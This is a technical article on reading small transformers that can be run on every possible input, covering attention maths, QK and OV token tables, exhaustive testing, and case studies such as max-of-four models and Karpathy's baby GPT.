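# Interpreting a small transformer whose every input can be tried

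## What a small transformer computes and what it means to read one

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and scores each symbol that could come next or be the answer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models now use it. Those models have billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers also train transformers with only a few thousand weights, on tasks as simple as picking the largest of four numbers. Some of these have so few possible inputs that a computer can run the model on all of them.

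A transformer small enough to test on every possible input is useful in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network. Researchers can record this model's complete input-output map, whereas they see only a sample of an ordinary language model's behaviour. They can also examine its weights matrix by matrix. Their aim is to produce a reading, which is an explicit account of the algorithm the model runs, based on its weights and intermediate values.

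### From tokens to logits

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For example, if the input is 17, 52, 8, 51, the right answer is 52. Each model has a vocabulary of 64 tokens, one layer, and about 8,300 weights.

The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix and replaces it with a vector, a list of 32 numbers. The vector for 52 is the same wherever 52 appears in the sequence. Attention, the next stage, doesn't account for order by itself either, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the position. The resulting four vectors, one at each position, are the start of the residual stream, the running total at each position to which every layer adds its output.

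Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each residual vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query $q$ with another position's key $k_j$, divided by the square root of the vector length $d$, is the attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

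The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the position the query came from. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. In this model, as in most language models, a mask stops each position from using later ones.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a model with programmed weights in which the roles of query, key and value are easy to see. It reverses the order of three short words, so that "cat_dog_sun=" continues as "sun_dog_cat". The key at each position is simply the position's number, counting from 1. The query is the number of the slot to copy, which for the first letter of the answer is 9. The score is minus the squared distance between query and key, so position 9 scores 0, its neighbours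 score −1, and all other positions score lower. The value is the identity of the token at that position, here the letter "s". (This model takes the single best position outright and has no softmax.)

The products of keys and queries in a trained model can be this tidy, though the keys and queries themselves rarely are. In the maximum-finding models, Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the key token. The scaled score rises by an average of 1.236 each time that token goes up by one. Only the last position produces the answer, so only its query matters. If each increase is exactly 1.236, softmax gives tokens 52 and 51 weights of about 0.775 and 0.225, and tokens 17 and 8 almost none.

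The last step multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives 64 logits, the model's raw scores for the possible output tokens. The model's answer is the token with the highest logit. If the head attended fully to one token, that token's logit would be about 21.7 above the others, based on the averages Gross and colleagues report. With the attention split as above, the logit for 52 should exceed the logit for 51 by roughly (0.775 − 0.225) × 21.7, or 11.9. This gap between the highest logit and the next highest is called the margin. After conversion to probabilities, a margin of 11.9 makes 52 about 150,000 times as likely as 51.

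Attention adds to the residual stream and erases nothing, so the embedding of the last token, 51, also reaches the unembedding without passing through the head. This direct path also contributes to the logits, but its entries have a typical size of about 2.5 in these models, too small to overturn a margin of 11.9.

Most transformers have a further stage after attention, the feed-forward layer, which Gross and colleagues left out. Vaswani and colleagues define it as

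$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Each neuron in the layer takes a weighted sum of the residual vector $x$ and replaces a negative result with zero. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the resulting number and adds the product to the stream. The layer processes each position separately, so it can transform information that attention has brought together but cannot move information between positions. Full-size transformers also rescale the residual vectors between stages, a step called layer normalisation that small research models often omit.

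A transformer's weights, such as the entries of the embedding matrix, stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, such as residual vectors, attention weights and logits, change with the input. Researchers can study the weights without running the model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model only a network's weights, written out as text, and compares the task to reading a program rather than watching a computation.

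The usual method for reading attention weights comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An attention head selects which positions to take information from and, separately, determines what that information does at its destination. Apart from the softmax, every step in a one-layer attention-only model is a matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply the matrices together in advance and get tables indexed by tokens, one for where the head attends and one for its effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on attention-only models because they had had much less success understanding feed-forward layers.

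### Why the inputs run out

A model's input domain is the set of all token sequences it can accept, or a finite subset that the researcher specifies in advance. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum sequence length, called its context length, has a finite domain. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and every sequence has exactly $n$ positions, there are $V^n$ sequences. If the model also accepts shorter sequences, the total is $V + V^2 + \dots + V^n$.

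*I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a model with hand-set weights, two tokens and a context length of five. It has 32 possible full-length sequences, or 62 counting the shorter ones, few enough to print on a page. The maximum-finding models have $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, which a computer can easily run through but are far too many for a person to read.

A finite domain helps little unless it is also fully enumerable, meaning small enough that we can run the model on every input. Language models have finite domains, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) relies on this when it treats the possible contexts as a set of states. But the models that Elhage and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of around 50,000 and a context length of 2,048, so the number of full-length inputs has more than 9,600 digits.

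Most sequences in those enormous domains are gibberish, as *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) notes in estimating how many contexts natural language uses. The same can be true of a small transformer's domain. If every training example ended in an equals sign, a researcher might reasonably restrict the domain to sequences that end in one. Claims about "every input" then apply only to those sequences, and the model may do anything on the rest.

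### Output, mechanism and task

It is easy to confuse what a small transformer outputs, how it computes those outputs, and what task its trainers set it. The complete input-output map specifies all the outputs but doesn't determine how the model computes them, as a very small example can show.

Take two tokens, a and b, and sequences of length two. The output should be 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two tokens, with a as 0 and b as 1. Here are two hand-made feed-forward networks (neither is a transformer) with two neurons each:

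- The comparing network has neurons $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and adds them.
- The counting network has neurons $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and subtracts twice the second from the first.

| Input | Output of both networks | Comparing neurons | Counting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a b | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b a | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
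| b b | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The output column covers every possible input, and the two networks' outputs are exactly the same, so testing outputs cannot tell them apart. Internally, the comparing network has a separate neuron for each order in which the tokens can differ, while the counting network ignores order and uses the number of b's.

We can tell the two networks apart by looking inside them or by ablation, which means replacing part of a model's computation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. If we set the second neuron to zero in each network, the comparing network gets "a b" wrong, outputting 0, but still gets "b b" right. The counting network still gets "a b" right but returns 2 for "b b".

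The reading "Count the b's and answer 1 if there is exactly one" thus matches every output of the comparing network but misdescribes how it works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a given set of inputs. A faithful account of the mechanism must match the model's steps as well as its outputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same definition of explanatory faithfulness. The definition can be applied only after someone has worked out which activations correspond to which step of the reading, and in practice that can be most of the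 work.

Researchers have disagreed about how some trained models work even though the models' outputs were never in doubt. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, learn different algorithms depending on their design. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of the original trained models, along with others, and concluded that the supposedly different transformers run the same algorithm. The 2025 paper's own experiments used 59 numbers, which makes only 3,481 possible pairs, but a full table of their sums would not have settled the disagreement.

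The task a model was trained on is also distinct from what it computes, because training only pushes the model towards the task. The maximum-finding models of Gross and colleagues are right on 99.92% of sequences on average, which leaves about 13,400 wrong answers per model. "It returns the largest number" describes what the researchers wanted, but it is slightly false as a description of the outputs, so a program that always returned the true maximum would be a slightly wrong reading of these models.

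In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models. It includes a 32-parameter network trained to find the position of the second-largest of three numbers, which it does correctly 98.5% of the time. The model is a recurrent network, which processes its input one number at a time, and not a transformer. ARC's researchers used their analysis of the network to build an improved version by hand, which scores 99.99%. Because the improved version performs better, it is not an exact account of what the trained network does.

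Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect these questions to an older distinction by the vision scientist David Marr between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. A neural network's implementation is fully known, because it is matrix multiplication with known weights, but researchers have to find the algorithm.

### What exhaustive checking buys

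These models are attractive because claims about them can be checked without sampling error. Suppose someone claims that a maximum-finding model never answers with a number absent from its input. If we tested 10,000 random sequences and found no failures, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In a domain of 16.8 million sequences, that still allows up to about 5,000 failures. Running every sequence either finds a counterexample or proves the claim for that model.

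Claims about the inside of a small transformer can also be checked on every input. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablate single weights in language models and have an automated system describe the inputs on which each ablation changes the prediction. They have to test each description on held-out text because nobody can list all possible text. In a fully enumerable model, one can list every affected input and compare the description with the whole list.

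ARC's researchers also study small models because, they argue, anyone who hopes to understand language models fully will first need to find models of a few hundred parameters easy to understand, and the field is not close to this. The largest of their models that they think they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model without fully understanding it. Both models take real numbers as input, so neither can be run on every possible input. By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should also let one calculate the model's accuracy from its structure, without relying on samples.

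Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer attention-only model to understanding a large database, where it is clear how the database works but there is far too much in it for anyone to hold in their head. Their tables had billions of entries. The corresponding tables for the maximum-finding models are 64 by 64, small enough for a person to look at a whole table at once.

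## Choosing a model and running it on every input

A researcher can record a model's complete input-output map only if the model has few enough possible inputs to run them all. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^n$ sequences of length $n$, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

Only the positions that can vary freely count towards $n$. The tutorial *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* trains a one-layer transformer to read eight digits from 0 to 3 and write them in reverse order with 1 added to each, where 3 wraps round to 0. The input 0 1 2 3 2 0 3 1 becomes 2 0 1 3 0 3 2 1. A full sequence has 17 positions: a start marker, the eight input digits and the eight answer digits. Only the input digits vary freely, because the marker never changes and the input determines the answer. So $4^8$, or 65,536, sequences fit the task, out of the $5^{17}$, or about 763 billion, that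 the model's five-token vocabulary allows. A ninth input digit would quadruple the number of sequences that fit the task and add only eight weights to the model's 365 or so.

| Model | Inputs | Size of domain | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby GPT | 3 tokens, 2 choices each | $2^3$ = 8 | 12,656 |
| Addition modulo 113 | pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 | $113^2$ = 12,769 | varies |
| Reverse and add 1 | 8 digits, 4 choices each | $4^8$ = 65,536 | about 365 |
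| Largest of four | 4 numbers, 64 choices each | $64^4$ = 16,777,216 | about 8,300 |
| Ten-digit adders | pairs of ten-digit numbers | $10^{20}$ | 10 to 62 |

The model with the most parameters in the table has the fewest inputs, and the models with the fewest parameters have by far the most inputs.

### Few parameters, too many inputs

The ten-digit adders come from a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs it, began by giving the task to two AI coding agents, which produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained model on the leaderboard had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) had reported a trained model with 57 parameters in March. Its second author is Anthropic's AI model.

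These models are so small because they reuse their parameters. The 57-parameter model places its ten digits at equal steps along an arc of a circle, so three parameters define the whole embedding table. It uses one matrix of ten numbers in the attention head, in the feed-forward layer and at the output. It also applies the same weights at every position, so longer numbers don't need a larger network.

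Parameter counts this low depend on the counting rules. The leaderboard counts a shared weight once and leaves out fixed position vectors. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a hand-coded model in which attention weights shrink tenfold with each step and so act as place values. Its author puts the total at 95 parameters if every non-zero matrix entry counts, 36 if identity matrices are excluded, and about 12 with looser conventions and some design changes.

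Each number runs from 0 to 9,999,999,999, so there are $10^{20}$ pairs, and no counting rule reduces that total. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 3,200 years to test them all. The contest therefore tests each model on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases. The 57-parameter model gets all 10,010 right.

Random pairs are a weak test of addition because the hardest cases are rare. Zarechnev and Claude note that chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, become exponentially rarer as they get longer. For a carry to start in the units column and run through all ten columns, the units must add up to at least 10, which 45 of the 100 digit pairs do, and each of the other nine columns must add up to exactly 9, which 10 of the 100 do. About 45 billion of the $10^{20}$ pairs qualify, and the chance that 10,000 random pairs include at least one of them is about 1 in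 220,000. A model could fail on all 45 billion and still get a perfect score on the random pairs. The ten edge cases include the longest carry chains only because whoever chose them knew in advance where an adder was likely to fail.

### Using symmetry to shorten the list

Fewer inputs need to be run if some are certain to give the same output. In the largest-of-four models, only the last position produces the answer. If the order of the first three tokens makes no difference, each unordered triple needs to be run only once with each last token. There are $66 \times 65 \times 64 / 6$ = 45,760 triples, including those with repeated numbers, and 64 choices for the last token, which makes 2,928,640 cases instead of 16,777,216. To get the right overall accuracy, each case has to be weighted by the number of orderings of its triple, which is six if the three numbers differ, three if two match,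 and one if all match.

This shortcut is exact only for a version of the model without position terms. The trained model's position vectors give 52 in first place a slightly different attention score from 52 in third place. If we remove those vectors, or give the first three positions the same one, reordering the tokens changes nothing beyond rounding error. The shortcut also depends on the model having only one layer. In a deeper model with a mask, the second and third positions would already contain information from the tokens before them, so order could matter even without position vectors.

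Results from the shortened list can still apply to the original model. If removing the position terms never changes any logit by more than $\delta$, then every answer with a margin above $2\delta$ stays the same. The remaining cases have to be run on the original model.

A model trained on a symmetric task may not treat its inputs symmetrically. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs, but only 6,441 if order is ignored, since $a + b = b + a$. A trained model may still get 5 + 80 right and 80 + 5 wrong, and with so few inputs there is little reason to risk missing such errors by testing each pair in only one order. The same applies to a public challenge in which researchers try to work out how a transformer labels a grid of 113 by 113 pairs.

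### What to record

Saving all the logits for every input is most useful, because the top answer alone doesn't show how close the others came. Storage is rarely a problem. The largest-of-four models produce 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, which take up about 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per logit, and the reversing model's full table takes up about 10 megabytes. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits doesn't change the probabilities, so it helps to subtract their average before comparing inputs.

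Giving the margin its own column lets the reader sort the near-ties to the top. These are the answers most likely to change when someone reruns the model on different hardware or with less precise numbers. The hand-coded adder with 36 parameters, for example, needs 64-bit numbers because it holds an entire sum in one activation, and 32-bit numbers keep only about seven decimal digits.

A third column records whether the answer is correct, and should stay blank where the task defines no right answer. A fourth records whether the input was in the training set or held out for testing. The reversing model shows why the fourth column is useful. The tutorial reports 100% accuracy on 5,536 held-out sequences and describes shuffling all 65,536 before setting the test set aside. However, the code it prints takes the first 60,000 in counting order for training, without shuffling. The first held-out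 sequence it displays is 3 2 2 2 1 2 0 0, number 60,000 in counting order, starting from zero. A shuffled list would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of having that sequence in that place.

The held-out set almost certainly consists of the last 5,536 sequences, all of which begin with 3. The correct final digit of the answer is then 0 for all of them, so the test doesn't measure whether the model gets that digit right on other unseen inputs. A table sorted by first digit would make the problem obvious, because the held-out rows would all be at the bottom.

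The best layout depends on the task. For pairs of numbers, a grid with one number down the side and the other across the top works well. A row of errors suggests trouble with one token, while errors along a diagonal where $a + b$ is constant suggest trouble with one sum. For four numbers, a grid of the largest against the second largest groups the cases the model is most likely to confuse. Trying several orders can help, since a pattern that is scattered in one may be obvious in another.

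### A model with eight inputs

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a transformer small enough to show all of this on one page. This "baby GPT" has two tokens, 0 and 1, and predicts the next token from the previous three. It has four layers, each with four attention heads and a feed-forward network, and its residual vectors have 16 numbers. It has 14 possible inputs, counting shorter contexts, but Karpathy used only the eight with three tokens.

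The training text was 111101111011110. Sliding a three-token window along it gives 12 examples, and Karpathy trained the model on them for 50 steps. ArthurChiao (2023), in *[译] GPT 是如何工作的*, translated the example into Chinese and included the code and its output. The commentary on the trained model gives probabilities for three of the eight contexts, and two more can be estimated from the training record.

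| Context | What followed it in training | Probability of 1 before training | Probability of 1 after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | never appeared | 50.4% | 73% |
| 010 | never appeared | 50.4% | – |
| 100 | never appeared | 50.4% | – |
| 110 | 1, twice | 50.4% | about 78% (average with 011) |
| 001 | never appeared | 54.8% | – |
| 011 | 1, twice | 54.8% | about 78% (average with 110) |
| 101 | 1, twice | 54.8% | 79% |
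| 111 | 1 three times, 0 three times | 54.8% | 45% |

The rows are sorted by their last token, which makes it easier to see that the untrained model's prediction depends almost entirely on that token. The prediction is 50.4% after a 0 and 54.8% after a 1. This is probably because the code uses the same table to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so each token's vector slightly raises its own score. The other starting weights are so small that attention and the feed-forward layers add very little.

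After training, the model gives 1 a probability of 79% after 101, where the training text always has a 1. After 111, where the text has each token half the time, it gives each a probability near 50%. Its probabilities after 110 and 011 can be estimated from the training loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the 12 examples, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The last recorded loss is 0.470. The six examples with 111 contribute about 0.349 of it and the two with 101 about 0.039. The remainder implies that the model gave the correct token an average probability of about 78% in the other four examples, and at least about 61% after each of the two contexts.

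The most surprising entry is 000, which never appeared in training. The model still gives 1 a probability of 73%, a margin of about 0.99. The margin is only 0.20 for 111, which appeared six times. So a large margin doesn't mean that the model was trained on many examples of that context.

Sources differ slightly on the figure. ArthurChiao gives 73% in the summary but 75% in a later sentence about unseen contexts "such as 000 or 100". Another Chinese version, *无需写代码能力,手搓最简单BabyGPT模型* from the technology outlet 机器之心, also gives 73%, but its translation of the later sentence has no number. The 75% may come from a rerun or from the prediction for 100.

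Karpathy attributes the lopsided predictions to the transformer's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others, and considers them desirable. Almost every input to a language model in use is new to it, so a model that fell back to 50% on anything unfamiliar would be useless.

This case may have a simpler explanation. Nine of the 12 training examples end in a 1, so a model that learned only how common each token is would predict 1 with a probability of 75% and have a loss of 0.562. The actual loss fell more and more slowly until it reached about that level, around step 30, and then fell faster. This suggests that the model first learned how common 1s are and only later how the context matters. On 000, it may still have been giving roughly its earlier prediction. If so, the other three unseen contexts should have had similar predictions at step 30. Anyone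 who reruns the notebook could check this by saving the whole table at every step.

### The table as a Markov chain

To generate text, the model picks a token at random using the probabilities it predicts, adds it to the end of the context and drops the oldest token. The context 101 can therefore change only to 010 or 011. The eight contexts and the probabilities of moving between them form a finite Markov chain, a process with a fixed set of states in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

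The same holds for any GPT-style model with a limited context. *Transformers as Markov processes* explains that this is because there are finitely many contexts, the model discards anything older than its current context, and its weights don't change between steps. Two long texts that end in the same context therefore have the same probabilities for what comes next. Karpathy points out that this description stops working once outside material, such as search results, enters the context.

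With the complete table, we can calculate how the model behaves over a long run without sampling from it. For the untrained baby GPT, the share of 1s in a long text settles at $0.504 / (1 - 0.548 + 0.504)$, or about 52.7%. If we always take the more likely token, the trained model produces a 0 after 111, then three 1s, which return it to 111, so it repeats 0111 forever. Its training text has four 1s between zeros, but the model's input holds only three tokens, so it is 111 after both the third 1 and the fourth.

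Random sampling can also produce contexts that were not in the training data. In the 20-token sample that ArthurChiao prints, the model reaches 010 on the 19th step by generating an unlikely 0 after 101. The next token then depends on the model's prediction for this unseen context.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* does the full calculation for a similar model. Its table of transitions is 14 by 14 because it includes shorter contexts. The model learned from a sequence of 40 digits in which each new digit depended on the three before it. Generation leaves the six short contexts within two steps and never returns to them. In the long run, the model spends nearly equal time in each context that appeared in training. How soon it settles into this pattern depends on temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. It takes about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, about 30 at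 2, and more than a million at 0.2.

### What the outputs leave open

All of these calculations use only the outputs. Eight probabilities fully describe the baby GPT's outputs on full-length contexts, so a list of eight numbers would reproduce them as well as the model's 12,656 parameters do. The table shows that the untrained model responds mainly to the last token, but the explanation came from the code and the size of the starting weights.

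A perfect table for the reversing model would leave a similar gap. According to the tutorial, attention fetches the right digit and the feed-forward layer then adds 1, but the outputs would be the same if attention did some of the adding. The tutorial also prints rough predictions for four positions in one sequence, calculated from the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer. At two of them, the top prediction is already the correct answer, with 1 added.

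## Multiplying the weights out into tables of tokens

Since a model's outputs don't determine how it computes them, the next step is to read its weights. The numbers in any single attention matrix depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates that has no effect on the model, so looking for a pattern in the query matrix alone rarely works. Multiplying the matrices together removes the arbitrary part and leaves tables indexed by tokens and positions.

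### Why single matrices mislead

Write a residual vector as a row $x$, so that its query is $xW_Q$, and let the key of another residual vector $y$ be $yW_K$. Their dot product is

$$(xW_Q)(yW_K)^\top = x\,W_QW_K^\top\,y^\top$$

The two weight matrices affect the score only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Now take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace $W_Q$ with $W_QA$ and $W_K$ with $W_KA^{-\top}$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. The product becomes

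$$W_QA\,(W_KA^{-\top})^\top = W_QA\,A^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$$

Every attention score stays the same, though both matrices may now look completely different. If the head has biases, the same change has to apply to them, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains.

For example, take the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1). Their dot product is 5, with the first coordinate contributing 3 and the second 2. With $A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the query becomes (1, 3) and the key (2, 1). The dot product is still 5, but the first coordinate now contributes 2 and the second 3, so it makes no sense to ask which coordinate really matters more.

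Even the overall size of a matrix is arbitrary, since doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this rescaling changes the gradients, which measure how the training loss responds to each weight. It can therefore change a ranking of heads by gradient size, even though the outputs stay the same.

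Similarly, we can replace the value matrix $W_V$ with $W_VR$ and the output matrix $W_O$ with $R^{-1}W_O$, for any invertible $R$, without changing the head's output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) therefore concludes that only the product $W_VW_O$ can be identified from that output.

The residual stream has no preferred coordinates either. Elhage and colleagues note that we could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In a model without normalisation, any invertible linear map could replace the rotation. Many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales each residual vector to a standard size, and *ARO* (2026) explains that rotations still leave these models' behaviour unchanged. So the fifth number in a residual vector has no meaning of its own. The fifth neuron in a feed-forward layer may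 have one, because the layer sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, and rotating the neurons' values first would change the result.

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that, under some technical conditions, the only other freedom of this kind in standard attention is reordering the heads. The paper counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. In tests on versions of the language model GPT-2, changes that the theory allows left the outputs the same to machine precision, and changes that it rules out produced large errors.

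The same count for a max-of-four model, whose head has 32 dimensions, gives $2 \times 32^2$ = 2,048 redundant dimensions. The free choice of coordinates for the residual stream adds another 1,024. The total is 3,072, more than a third of the model's 8,320 parameters.

Models with rotary position embeddings have less freedom because they rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. This puts a rotation between $A$ and $A^{-1}$, so the two no longer cancel in general, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026). Wang and Wang find that the remaining freedom in the usual design is to rotate and rescale each pair of query and key coordinates. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom. In these models, the score also depends on the distance between the two positions, so a researcher needs a separate table of scores for each distance.

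### The tables for one layer and one head

In a model with one layer, one head, and no biases or normalisation, let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with one row for each of the $V$ tokens, and $U$ the unembedding matrix. For an input $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the residual vector at position $j$ starts as $E_{t_j} + P_j$, where $P_j$ is the position vector. Only the last position, $n$, produces the answer.

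Following Gross and colleagues, we can sort out the position vectors first. The query always comes from position $n$, so we add $P_n$ to every row of $E$ and call the result $E^q$. On the key side, we add the average position vector to every row of $E$ and call the result $\bar E$. What remains of each position vector after subtracting the average is $\hat P_j$. Multiplying out the model then gives five tables:

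| Table | Formula | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK table, $S$ | $E^qW_QW_K^\top\bar E^\top/\sqrt d$ | $V \times V$ | score from a query token to a key token |
| QK position term, $S'$ | $E^qW_QW_K^\top\hat P^\top/\sqrt d$ | $V \times n$ | extra score for a key's position |
| OV table, $L$ | $\bar EW_VW_OU$ | $V \times V$ | effect on a logit of attending fully to a token |
| OV position term, $L'$ | $\hat PW_VW_OU$ | $n \times V$ | extra effect of that token's position |
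| Direct path, $D$ | $E^qU$ | $V \times V$ | effect of the last token that bypasses attention |

The whole model is now

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(S_{t_n,t_j} + S'_{t_n,j}\right), \qquad \text{logits} = \sum_j a_j\left(L_{t_j} + L'_j\right) + D_{t_n}$$

where $L_{t_j}$ means the row of $L$ for token $t_j$. These formulas are exact apart from rounding. The arbitrary coordinates have all cancelled, because every table starts and ends with tokens, positions or logits. For a max-of-four model, the five tables have 12,800 entries in total, and they give the logits for all 16.8 million inputs. They have more entries than the model has parameters, but the entries aren't independent, since every table passes through vectors of only 32 numbers.

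To set the softmax aside, Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that we run the model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* works through the QK and OV calculations for another one-layer model that finds the largest integer in a list.

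Some patterns in these tables have no effect, or belong equally well in a different table:

- Adding a constant to a whole row of the QK table changes nothing, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves. Entries are comparable within a row but not between rows.
- Adding a constant to a whole row of the OV table or direct path has no effect either, because it raises all the logits equally.
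- Attention weights add up to 1. We can therefore add the same list of numbers to every row of the OV table and subtract it from every row of the direct path without changing any logit. A pattern shared by all the rows of the OV table is really a fixed preference for certain answers.

The tables can also show mistakes that a model is bound to make. In a one-layer model, the QK table links the current token to an earlier one, and the OV table links the earlier token to the prediction, but no table links all three. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head that attends back to "keep" and makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely.

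### An example with nine inputs

A model constructed for illustration has tokens 0, 1 and 2, takes two of them as input, and should output the larger. Each row of its QK table is 0, 1.386, 2.773, which makes the attention weight on token $k$ proportional to $4^k$. Its OV table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it copies tokens. The model has no position terms and, to begin with, no direct path.

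On the input (1, 0), tokens 1 and 0 get attention in the ratio 4 to 1. The logits for tokens 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and the answer is 1. A natural reading of the model is that it attends to the larger token and copies it, and this rule gives the right answer on all nine inputs.

Now suppose the model also has a direct path that adds 0.7 to the logit of the last token.

| Input | Attention on first, last | Logits without direct path | Logits with direct path | Answer with direct path |
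|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.7, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 1.5, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.06, 0, 0.94 | 0.06, 0, 1.64 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | **0 (wrong)** |
| 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1.7, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 1.5 | 2 |
| 2, 0 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.06, 0, 0.94 | 0.76, 0, 0.94 | 2 |
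| 2, 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.9, 0.8 | **1 (wrong)** |
| 2, 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1.7 | 2 |

The model now fails on (1, 0) and (2, 1), where the larger token comes first and exceeds the second by only one. The reading still describes the QK and OV tables correctly, since neither has changed, but it leaves out the direct path. The complete input-output map makes this omission obvious.

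A smaller direct path would be easier to miss. If it added 0.5, all nine answers would be right and would match the reading. The path would still be detectable from the margins. According to the reading, (0, 1) and (1, 0) should both have a margin of 0.6, but the actual margins would be 1.1 and 0.1.

Faults in different parts of the model can produce the same wrong answers. Suppose we remove the direct path and add a position term that multiplies the last token's attention by 6 relative to the first token's. On (1, 0), the ratio of attention becomes 4 to 6, so the model answers 0. On (2, 1), it becomes 16 to 24, so the model answers 1. The other seven answers stay right. The model with the 0.7 direct path gives the same answer on every input, but its errors come from the direct path, while this model's errors come from attending to the wrong token. The two models have different logits, and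 their tables show that the difference comes from these two faults.

### Reading the 151 max-of-four models

Gross and colleagues trained and analyzed 151 models of this design, each with a single head and no biases. Training each model on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, took under an hour on one processor. They examined one model closely and then checked whether their description of it held for all 151.

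In a picture of the main model's QK table, the scores rise from left to right as the key token gets larger, and the rows look much alike. To measure how much alike they are, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a sum of simple ones:

$$S = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2u_2v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $u_i$ is a column of numbers and each $v_i^\top$ is a row, both scaled to length 1. In each simple table, every row is a multiple of $v_i^\top$. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ give the sizes of the simple tables, from largest to smallest. If $\sigma_1$ is much bigger than the rest, one row pattern and one column pattern describe nearly the whole table.

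Before division by $\sqrt d$, the table's first singular value averages about 7,800 across the 151 models and its second about 13. The entries of $u_1$ are all close to 0.124, or about $1/\sqrt{64}$, so the query token makes almost no difference. The entries of $v_1$ rise steadily with the key token. This raises the scaled score by an average of 1.236 per step, which multiplies attention by $e^{1.236}$, or about 3.44. In the constructed example, the factor was 4.

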